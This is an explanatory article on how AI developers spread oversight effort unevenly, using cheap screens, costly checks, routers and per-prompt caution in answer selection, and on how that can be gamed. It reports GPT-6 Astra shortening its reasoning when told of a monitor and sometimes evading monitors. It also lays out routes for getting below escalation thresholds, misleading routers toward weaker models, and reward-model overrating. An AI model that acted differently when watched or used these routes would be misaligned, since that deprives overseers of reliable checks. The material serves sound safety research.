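# Can users or models game AI oversight that spends more effort on some prompts than on others?

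## What it means to spend oversight effort unevenly

Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, check the prompts that users or other programs send to a model and the answers it sends back. A prompt and its answer together make up an exchange. Some checks take very little computing power, such as a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that runs on every exchange. Others take a lot of computing power or human time, such as having a second large model work through the exchange at length or having a person read it. Developers commonly use these more demanding checks on only some exchanges.

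*Oversight effort* is the resources a system uses to check one exchange. An *allocation rule* sets how much effort each exchange gets, based on an observed quantity called the *allocation signal*, such as a risk score, an estimate of how hard the question is, or a model's own report of what it did. For example, a rule might send every exchange with a risk score above 0.8 to a human reviewer, in which case the risk score is the signal. Basing effort on the signal saves money, but it also lets anyone who can change the signal influence how much effort an exchange gets. How far users and models can exploit this depends on what they can see, what they can change, and what they give up by changing it.

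### What a rule can vary

A rule can vary how much computation each prompt gets. A simple way to check an answer is to have the model produce several and take a majority vote. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) choose the number of answers to sample on each prompt x, written b(x), to maximize expected accuracy, E[Acc(x, b(x))], while keeping average computation, E[C(b(x))], at or below a limit B. They give each prompt the b that maximizes Acc(x, b) − λC(b), where λ is a penalty per unit of computation, and raise λ until the average is within the limit.

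Nobody knows Acc(x, b) for a new prompt without running the computation first, so a small classifier is trained to predict the right budget b from 16 features that take little compute to obtain, including the prompt's length, its word count, whether it contains numbers or fractions, and an estimate of the model's uncertainty from a single quick pass. Whoever writes the prompt controls nearly all of these features. On competition math problems, with an average budget of two answers per prompt, using the classifier to set budgets raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51.7% under a uniform budget to 56.2%. The test set was small (200 questions) and the goal was accuracy, not safety, but dividing a fixed budget among safety checks poses the same problem, with "caught" in place of "correct."

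A rule can also vary *conservatism*, which is how strongly it discounts high scores from a reward model and stays close to the language model's ordinary answers. A reward model is a learned scorer that estimates the quality of an answer and can be wrong. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets conservatism separately for each prompt, based on the spread of reward scores among the sampled answers.

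The rule can also vary the chance of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors test whether people still understand research that AI has largely produced. With a fixed number of audits per period, the auditors may pick cases by importance, by automated signs of risk, at random, or by some mixture. The proposal calls for keeping a portion random so that trends remain visible.

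Deployed systems combine these approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations touching on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower "safety reasoner." The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. This is also a form of caution, but it depends on the account and works by refusal rather than by choosing among sampled answers. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review, sometimes followed by human review.

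### Why not check everything equally

Uneven oversight saves compute because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose that 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and that a lightweight screen flags nearly all of them, along with 1% of the harmless ones. A more compute-intensive check then runs on only about 10,100 prompts. That takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run it on the full million, plus the compute for the screen, and the only extra misses are harmful prompts that the screen failed to flag.

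*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic, in which only what a low-compute check flags goes on to a check that uses more compute. The cascade sent about 5.5% of production traffic to its second stage, refused 0.05% of queries, and used roughly a fortieth of the compute of an earlier system that ran one classifier over everything. Uneven effort accounts for only part of that reduction, because the classifiers were also newer and better optimized.

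In the round-number example, about 99% of the flagged exchanges are harmless, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats this as normal in deployment. Developers therefore tend to set the threshold to fit their review capacity, so that harmless traffic does not exceed it. In one earlier experiment that the benchmark takes as a model, only 2% of an AI agent's work records could go to human reviewers. A threshold chosen this way reflects how much can be reviewed and may be far from the point where exchanges become safe.

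Developers sometimes choose full coverage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors for signs of misaligned behavior in all of the model's tool-using work for customers, "with significant compute cost."

### Error and gaming

An allocation signal can be wrong by accident. A chemistry teacher's question may score as dangerous, and a harmful request in dull language may score as safe. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem with computation, where a system with poor estimates of difficulty may waste effort on easy inputs and stop too early on hard ones. Errors like these go in both directions and would be the same if nobody knew the rule existed, so a developer can measure them on last month's traffic and expect next month's to look similar.

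*Gaming* is changing the signal, or where one acts, to change the oversight effort received without changing what that effort is meant to detect. The errors then favor whoever is gaming, and earlier measurements no longer hold because the traffic has changed in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so a school might use it to select pupils. Parents who find out can buy an attic full of unread books, which raises the count without making the child a better student.

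Buying the books would have been an improvement if they had made the child a better student. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes the underlying target for the better, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. A user improves a request by dropping its dangerous half, but games the screen by keeping that half and rewording it.

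Gaming in this sense need not be malicious. If a classifier flags a nurse's question about overdoses and the nurse rewords it, that fits the definition because the signal changes while the substance stays the same, but the nurse has only corrected the classifier's error. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users, suggests editing the earlier message before retrying when an automatic check has moved a conversation to a less capable model. So a developer cannot simply treat rewording as a sign of bad intent. Honest users may well do most of it, because most flagged traffic is harmless.

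How much gaming to expect depends on how hard it is. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant, who knows f, may then change an input from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's *best response* is the y that maximizes its payoff, f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2, and Contestant changes a rejected input only if it can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2. Jury should therefore judge a classifier by how well it does after Contestant responds, not by its accuracy on the original inputs.

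An allocation rule fits this order of play, since the developer sets it before the prompts arrive. However, Contestant wins acceptance outright, whereas someone who games an allocation rule usually gets only a lower-effort check, or a lower chance of being checked, and still has to get past whatever oversight remains.

The analogy can hold even though developers do not publish their rules. OpenAI, for example, leaves details that attackers could use out of its public card. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its outcomes, though they allow that secrecy may turn out to be necessary for some problems. It is cautious to assume that the developer has announced the rule, but this overstates the danger wherever learning the rule is slow or expensive.

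### What users and models can see and change

Users choose the prompts and can use what they learn from one attempt in the next. They see outcomes, though not scores or thresholds. According to Anthropic's help page, a notice tells the user when the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them, and an outsider who wrote that text can also influence the signal. Anthropic also considers signals of how much it trusts an account, which are harder to influence because rewording a prompt doesn't change them. It also charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards." This charge raises c in the two-move game.

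Some of the signals that determine how much effort a prompt gets are designed for users to change. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model partly on explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this." These users wanted more effort and could legitimately ask for it. OpenAI also kept training the router on user behavior, including when users switched models, so over time users influenced how the router chose a model as well as the signals it received.

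Unlike a user, a model does not choose its prompts, but it writes the answer and often a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. Monitors take signals from both. A model can adapt to oversight through training. If training rewards answers that pass a check, habits that get answers past the check become more common, including ones the developer never wanted. The model need not plan this or be aware of it. A single conversation may reveal almost nothing about the oversight rule, but a training run covers a vast number of exchanges and can gradually fit the model to it.

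A model can also adapt by reasoning about the check as it works. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean chain-of-thought reasoning about how the developer will grade, reward or monitor the model. "Oversight gaming" is its narrower term for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what an evaluation result should mean. In one test, just telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was present could make its reasoning disproportionately short, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

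These measurements depend on interpreting what a model writes, and OpenAI cautions that its judgments about oversight gaming do not establish cause. The measurements are evidence that a model's behavior can change depending on whether a monitor is present. To game an allocation rule, a model would also have to adjust its behavior to how much checking a particular prompt will get.

### One budget, three rules

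Imagine a service that receives 10,000 prompts a day and can run 1,000 intensive reviews. A lighter screen gives every prompt a risk score, and 500 of the prompts look risky. These numbers are illustrative. Each of the following rules uses all 1,000 reviews.

| Rule | The 500 risky-looking prompts | The next 500 by score | The other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every prompt the same chance of review | 10% | 10% | 10% |
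| Review the 1,000 highest scores | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Review all 500 risky-looking prompts, plus 500 of the rest at random | 100% | about 5.3% | about 5.3% |

The 5.3% chance of review comes from spreading 500 random reviews over 9,500 prompts. The rule that reviews the highest scores also uses 500 reviews on those prompts, but they all go to the 500 highest-scoring ones, so the other 9,000 have no chance of review. Random reviews create an *audit floor*, a minimum chance of review that applies however a prompt looks. Whether 5.3% deters anyone depends on what happens to the people who are caught.

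Users or models might exploit rules like these by four routes:

- **Disguise:** changing how a prompt or an answer looks, so that something that belongs among the 500 scores like one of the 9,500.
- **Learning the rule:** working out from repeated outcomes where the line falls.
- **Exhausting effort:** driving up the cost of checking, for instance with harmless exchanges that look risky, until 1,000 reviews no longer cover what they should.
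- **Staying where checks are thin:** leaving the signal alone and acting just below the threshold, or in a kind of work that the rule barely covers.

Disguising a prompt gains nothing under the flat 10% rule, because the review rate doesn't depend on how the prompt looks. But the rule also leaves 450 of the 500 risky-looking prompts unreviewed on an average day.

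## How a cheap screen decides which prompts get a costly check

A cascade directs more review effort to exchanges that appear risky. Every exchange gets a low-effort check, here called the *screen*, which produces a score. Exchanges that score above a threshold *escalate* to a high-effort check, which usually makes the final decision. A user or model that can keep the score below the threshold avoids the high-effort check.

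A cascade of this kind catches a harmful exchange only if both checks flag it:

catch rate = (share of harmful exchanges that the screen escalates) × (share of those that the costly check flags)

If the screen escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the costly check flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect costly check would raise that only to 90%, because it would never run on the 10% that the screen didn't escalate. The screen therefore limits how much the cascade can catch, and it is usually the weaker of the two checks because it has to use little enough compute to run on every exchange.

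### Anthropic's cascade

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe replaced an older one that used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Users could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text so that the prompt classifier missed it, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. The team therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which processes the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and scores each new piece in the context of the whole conversation. Running it on everything took 50% more computation than running the old pair.

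To save compute, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. This screen used about a third as much compute and escalated only what it flagged. Because a flag from the larger classifier means a refusal, the team set its threshold to flag just 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI models. The screen's flags only trigger another check, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.

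When the screen raises a false alarm, the second check uses some extra computing power, but the user may never notice. The final system escalated 5.5% of exchanges and refused 0.05%, so the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. If the screen had refused everything above the same threshold, it would have blocked about one exchange in 18.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the screen accounts for about 77% of total compute and that roughly 10% of traffic escalates to the costly check. These two figures are consistent. If the costly check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the screen uses 1/3. When a share e of traffic escalates, average compute per exchange is 1/3 + e, and the screen accounts for (1/3) / (1/3 + e) of it. Setting that fraction to 77% gives e = 0.10. The total is then 0.43 units, less than half of what running the costly check on every exchange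 would use. The whole upgrade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer and better optimized costly check accounts for a factor of 3 by itself.

The screen now accounted for 77% of the remaining computation and the escalated checks for the other 23%, so the team replaced the screen with a *linear probe*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

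In the final system, the probe runs throughout the answer, and the system averages the probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an escalation. If the average crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Wording that lowers the probe's score therefore makes escalation less likely, and it also lowers the final score if the exchange escalates anyway.

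Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
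| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade with a small classifier as screen | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe as screen | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Moving from one exchange classifier to a cascade did not visibly reduce robustness. The lower rate in the last row is weak evidence of improvement because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about one time in nine. No attack in the bounty program got detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find such attacks on the cascade with the small classifier, using substantial effort and automated tools.

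### Escalating the uncertain cases

Anthropic's screen escalates whatever looks most harmful. Google DeepMind tested a different rule for Gemini, its family of language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as harmful, and sends only those in between to a full language model for a verdict.

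A cascade that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower error rate than Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The cascade can beat Flash only because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

Users control the length of their prompts, and probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a small harmful part. The team designed a probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens instead, which helped. But their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defense.

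Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build the same idea into a single classifier. It starts as a linear probe and can then add terms for pairs of activations, triples, and so on up to groups of five:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Each z is an activation and each w is a weight learned in training. After adding each set of terms, the classifier converts s into a probability of harm and stops if the result is confident enough. With a cutoff of 0.1, for example, it stops once the probability falls below 10% or rises above 90%. (An attacker can also try to keep such a classifier from stopping, which raises its cost.)

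Stopping early often gave accuracy close to the full polynomial's for only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But across four language models, the full polynomial itself beat the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points of F1 on the test set. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct.

### When the screen is confidently wrong

All of these designs depend on the screen rating harmful content as at least suspicious or uncertain. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The cascade applies fixed text patterns, then a simple classifier based on word and character frequencies, then a small neural network. When attacks came from collections not included in the training data, the simple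 classifier confidently labelled 72% of them harmless, so they never reached the neural network. The classifier gave almost no weight to vocabulary that was missing from its training data, so unfamiliar attacks received low scores instead of uncertain ones. Sending 20% of these unfamiliar prompts to the neural network raised the cascade's F1 score from 43.5 to 57.3, which is still poor.

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) measured how much harm a weak screen can do. They studied requests to websites instead of prompts to language models, but the structure is the same. They left one family of attacks at a time out of the data used to train and tune the screens, then tested the screens on that family. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker requests files that the website isn't supposed to share. Jev, a commercial model that quickly returns a yes-or-no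 probability, escalated 99% of these attacks on its own. To save money, the researchers then put cheaper screens in front of Jev, each forwarding the 20% of traffic it ranked most suspicious.

| Screen in front of Jev | Unseen path-traversal attacks escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Hand-written rules | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other attack families | 79% |
| N-gram model, which scores short runs of characters | 19% |

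Jev catches nearly all of these attacks when it receives them, so by the formula, almost all of the loss comes from the screen. The n-gram model forwarded 20% of traffic but only about 19% of the attacks, no better than a random draw. When its training data included path traversal, it escalated 97% of these attacks on its own, so a developer who tested it only on the kinds of attack it was trained on would have missed the problem.

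The hand-written rules missed many attacks on recently discovered vulnerabilities. Jev alone escalated 98% of 423 such attacks, while the cascade that applied the rules first escalated 73%. Most of the attacks that bypass a login contained nothing the rules react to, so they scored zero.

A tight review budget can cause misses even when the screen isn't weak. When Kisielewicz and colleagues set Jev's threshold to escalate 5% of harmless traffic, it escalated at least 97.6% of every unseen family. When they allowed only 0.1% of harmless traffic to escalate, it caught between 82% and 97%, depending on the family.

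### Why checks that fail together add little

The second check cannot catch anything the screen missed. It can clear the screen's false alarms, but it clears fewer of them if the two checks make the same mistakes.

A check's *likelihood ratio* is the chance that it flags a harmful case divided by the chance that it flags a harmless one. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, in which software judges which attacks on a model succeeded. In the example, 5% of attacks succeed, so the odds of success are 1 to 19. A crude scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A flag therefore raises the odds to 3 to 19, which means that only about 14% of flagged attacks succeeded.

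A judge could then recheck the flagged cases. If it flags 85% of successes and 10% of failures, its ratio is 8.5. If the screen and the judge make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply to 25.5, and 57% of the cases that both flag are real successes. Adding the judge raises precision but lowers the catch rate from 90% to 76.5%. These numbers come from a calculation, not an experiment.

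If the judge instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the scorer, it flags every case the scorer sends it, whether or not the attack succeeded. Its likelihood ratio on those cases is 1, so its verdict adds no information. Noumi and colleagues warn that two differently worded prompts to the same model amount to "one detector with extra latency."

If the costly check clears the screen's false alarms well, the developer can set the screen's threshold low, which makes it harder for users or models to game the screen by staying below it. If the costly check repeats those false alarms, the developer has to raise the threshold or refuse more harmless users.

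### Why sound parts can make an unsound cascade

An older result on image classifiers shows another way a cascade can fail. A *certified* classifier labels an image and, when it can, guarantees that no change below a set size would alter the label. Some researchers combined such classifiers into cascades that try each one in order and return the first answer that comes with a guarantee, presenting that guarantee as the cascade's own.

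Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that this reasoning is wrong. Suppose classifier A cannot guarantee any label for an image of a 4, so the cascade moves on to classifier B, which guarantees that its answer will stay "4" if the image changes slightly. After a tiny change, B would still answer "4," but A may now be able to guarantee "9," and because A comes first, the cascade returns "9." Both guarantees hold, but each covers only that classifier's own answer, not which classifier the cascade uses.

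In the worst of the 15 settings, a cascade's supposed guarantee of correct answers covered 96.3% of images of handwritten digits. When the researchers searched for small changes to the images that exploited the flaw, the cascade stayed correct on only 11.2%. The best single classifier in that cascade had a valid guarantee on 95.5%. The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where one cascade fell from 56.7% to 50.1%, still above its best single classifier's 46.4%. The cascade did worse than its best single classifier in 7 of the 15 settings, all with handwritten digits. The other eight results do not establish that cascading helped, because a search can miss harmful changes that a valid guarantee would rule out.

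In safety cascades for language models, which don't offer certificates like these, a small change to a prompt can also change which check determines the outcome. A developer who has tested each check separately therefore still has to test them together.

### Sending prompts to different models

A router similarly decides which model answers a prompt. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, which already used the general GPT-5 router described earlier, would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. As in a cascade, a conversation gets this extra care only if the system detects such signs.

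Routing can also affect safety by accident when one model refuses harmful requests less reliably than another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four routers that choose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. These routers estimate how likely the stronger model is to give the better answer, without assessing whether the prompt is dangerous. On 250 harmful prompts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral to 76%. The researchers set each router to send about half of the prompts to each model, then added text to the prompts to mislead the router. On the most vulnerable router, the share of prompts going to Mixtral rose from 50% to 96%, and harmful answers rose from 43% to 73%. On the other three, the most effective attack raised harmful answers by 7 to 14 percentage points.

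RerouteGuard, the defense that Zhang and colleagues propose, is a small model that screens prompts before they reach the router. It compares each new prompt with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest that someone has added misleading text. It cut the success rate of known attacks from around 90% or more to zero, and on average it blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal prompts. When attackers had full access to the router and also tuned their text against the defense, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded. The main test used simple prompts that attackers wanted to push toward the expensive model, so it is less direct evidence about harmful prompts pushed toward the weaker one.

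Zhang and colleagues also combined the four routers' decisions by vote. The attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because text that misled one router usually misled the others.

### Repairing the screen

The failed vote suggests combining checks that use different kinds of evidence. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less compute. The team tuned the weights for combining scores on its test data, but equal weights did almost as well. Majhi and colleagues found that one of their simple classifiers and the neural network shared only 23% of their errors on familiar kinds of attack.

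In Anthropic's final system, the separate classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe has escalated, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe scored as safe.

Screening the answer along with the prompt has better support. Users can word a prompt however they like, but they gain nothing unless the answer contains usable information. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests split into scattered pieces often became detectable once the model started to answer, because the answer put the pieces back together. Their exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, had about half the vulnerability rate of the separate prompt and answer classifiers. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the team believes this made little difference. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini that score only the prompt, and they call scoring answers an important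 next step. Checking answers from every model behind a router would also reduce what users gain by misleading the router.

A developer can also run two screens on every exchange and let it through only if neither flags it. If each screen misses 10% of harmful exchanges independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same 10%, the second catches nothing extra. In both cases, the second screen can add false alarms. Two screens that each flag 5% of harmless traffic can together escalate almost 10% of it. To stay within a fixed budget, the developer then has to raise both flagging thresholds, which may cancel the benefit of the second screen.

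Kisielewicz and colleagues found roughly that. With the share of harmless traffic held constant, escalating whenever either of two models raised a flag never caught significantly more unseen attacks than using the better model alone. Asking one model the same question in four ways and escalating when its answers disagreed caught fewer attacks than using its ordinary score. Adding a measure of how unfamiliar a request looked raised ModernBERT's escalation of unseen path traversal from 81% to 87%, but made little difference for other families.

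For certified image classifiers, Mangal and colleagues proved that a form of weighted voting does preserve the guarantee. The winning label needs enough guaranteed votes to stay ahead even if every classifier without a guarantee switches to the runner-up. This requires running every classifier on every image, which loses the compute savings of a cascade, and their first experiments suggest that real gains in certified accuracy are hard to get. For language models, requiring two checks to agree is most useful when they add almost no compute and fail on different exchanges. It still lets through anything that both checks confidently get wrong. Only reviews that ignore the scores, such as random ones, can reach those exchanges.

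## Setting caution prompt by prompt when choosing among sampled answers

A developer can have the model write several answers to a prompt, score them all and return one, instead of running a second check. Best-of-Tails, the method from Hsu and colleagues, uses those scores to set its level of caution for each prompt. Anyone who can influence the scores can therefore influence how heavily the method relies on them.

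### Why the top score can mislead

The simplest selection rule is *best-of-N*. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. With a perfect reward model, a larger N could only help. But real reward models make mistakes, and the top-scoring answer is especially likely to be one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

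Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe a wrong answer that a reward model ranked first out of 1,000. The problem was to find how much more laundry one person did than another. The answer halved the wrong number, but it was long and set out in numbered steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by N = 512.

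Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the model rarely writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because the sample also contains more unusual answers that the reward model may overrate. Multiplying N by 100 makes this term ten times larger. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the actual shortfall grows at about this rate.

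Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N increases or changes direction exactly once. So there is often a best N, but it can differ between prompts, and a developer usually can't tell what it is for any one of them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic weights

A developer can also keep N large and pick among the answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. *Soft best-of-N* gives an answer with score r the weight

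exp(r/λ)

and picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The smaller λ is, the closer this comes to always picking the top score. Hsu and colleagues call this rule optimistic because it relies heavily on high scores being right.

*Inference-Time Pessimism*, from Huang and colleagues, uses weights that grow only in a straight line:

max(0, (r − c)/β)

β sets the amount of caution. The system computes the cutoff c from the scores of the sampled answers so that the weights average 1. If four answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.775. The top answer then has a 44% chance of being selected and the last a 6% chance. If β is 0.01, the cutoff rises to 0.91 and only the top answer can be selected. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed β, the shortfall has a limit that does not grow as N increases.

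Hsu and colleagues use a simpler weight, r/λ, without the cutoff. Raising a score from 0.45 to 0.90 doubles this weight. With λ = 0.1, the same increase multiplies the optimistic weight by about 90, so one badly overrated answer can dominate the selection.

### How Best-of-Tails sets the caution

Best-of-Tails moves between these two kinds of weighting, depending on the prompt:

1. Sample N answers and score each one from 0 to 1.
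2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, r₁, r₂ and so on, and take the top K, where K is about √N.
3. Estimate κ, which describes how the scores are spread near the top, with the *Hill estimator*: κ = (1/K) Σ ln[(1 − r_{K+1})/(1 − rᵢ)], summing over the top K scores.
4. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant.
5. Give each answer the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).
6. Pick one answer at random according to the weights.

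As α approaches 1, the weight approaches the optimistic exp(r/λ). At α = 2, it is 1 + r/λ, which is linear in r. Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts in most of their experiments, so about half the prompts get an α above 1.5.

They describe a large κ as a "heavy tail," which is an unusual use of the term. A heavy-tailed quantity normally has no upper limit and occasionally takes enormous values, as wealth does, but these scores cannot exceed 1. Hsu and colleagues look at the distance below the maximum, 1 − r, and assume that the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ is 0.25, one answer in 10,000 scores above 0.9. If κ is 2, about 32% do. A heavy tail here means that many answers score close to the maximum. (The term fits better if one looks at 1/(1 − r), which has no upper limit and does have a heavy tail in the usual sense.)

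They argue that a heavy tail calls for more caution because most answers already score well, so there is less to gain from favoring the highest scores, where the reward model's errors may be worst. When the tail is light, high-scoring answers are rare, and the rule has to favor them strongly to pick them at all. But they take the reward model's average error as given. The system calculates κ from the scores alone, so it cannot use κ to tell a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one.

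The following example uses illustrative numbers, not the paper's. It has nine answers, so K = 3, and κ₀ is 0.5.

| Top three scores | Fourth-highest score | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 0.82, 0.81, 0.805 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.95, 0.945, 0.942 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 1.17 |

In the first row, the top three scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 below the maximum, and the fourth is 0.20 below. The Hill estimator averages ln 4, ln 2 and ln 1.33, which gives 0.79. The other five scores have no effect on α, so the caution for this prompt depends on whatever determines the top four.

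The third row has the highest scores but gets much less caution than the first, because the estimator measures the gap between the top scores and the next one, which is tiny here. The difference in α has a large effect. With λ = 0.01, which Hsu and colleagues use in one experiment, an answer scoring 0.95 is about 2.8 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.50 when α is 1.61, and about 33 times as likely when α is 1.17.

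### What the experiments found

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on answers from three fairly small language models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B, with four reward models. The tasks were GSM8K, competition math problems, and college-level multiple-choice questions in math and chemistry. They varied N from 1 to 1,024. They also tested open-ended requests with an even smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, but used another reward model's score as the "true" quality, so that result shows less about whether the answers were actually better.

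Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then got worse as N grew. The pessimistic rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule without the later decline. It beat every other rule when Mistral-7B was paired with one reward model on competition math, but in other pairings it only matched best-of-N or the pessimistic rule.

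Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples. In large samples, the standard error of the Hill estimate is about κ/√K. With 49 answers, K is 7 and the standard error is about 38% of κ. With 1,024 answers, it is still about 18%. A service that samples only a handful of answers per prompt to save compute would set its caution largely by chance.

### Who could shape the top scores

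Hsu and colleagues do not test what happens when someone tries to change the level of caution, and neither do Huang and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues, or Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues mention adversarial prompting only as future work. The formulas show what someone would need to change, but not how hard that would be in practice.

Users influence the scores through the prompt. A prompt for a short answer in a fixed format will probably produce similar answers with similar scores, while an open-ended prompt will probably produce a wider spread of scores. But users don't normally see the scores, and most want the best answer, so they have no reason to interfere. Lower caution helps a user get a bad answer only if the reward model overrates that answer and the model writes it. The first condition is realistic, since *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring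 Models* (2026) gives examples of altered text that misleads reward models, some of it still quite readable.

More caution isn't always safer, either. If the reward model correctly gives a harmful answer a score of 0.50, a cautious rule makes that answer more likely to be picked, because it discounts the reward model's good judgments along with its bad ones. In the example above, raising α from 1.17 to 1.61 cuts the advantage of an answer scoring 0.95 over the harmful one from 33-fold to 2.8-fold. Someone who wants the harmful answer would therefore prefer more caution. The original version of Inference-Time Pessimism offers some protection because it gives no weight to answers below a cutoff, which Best-of-Tails lacks.

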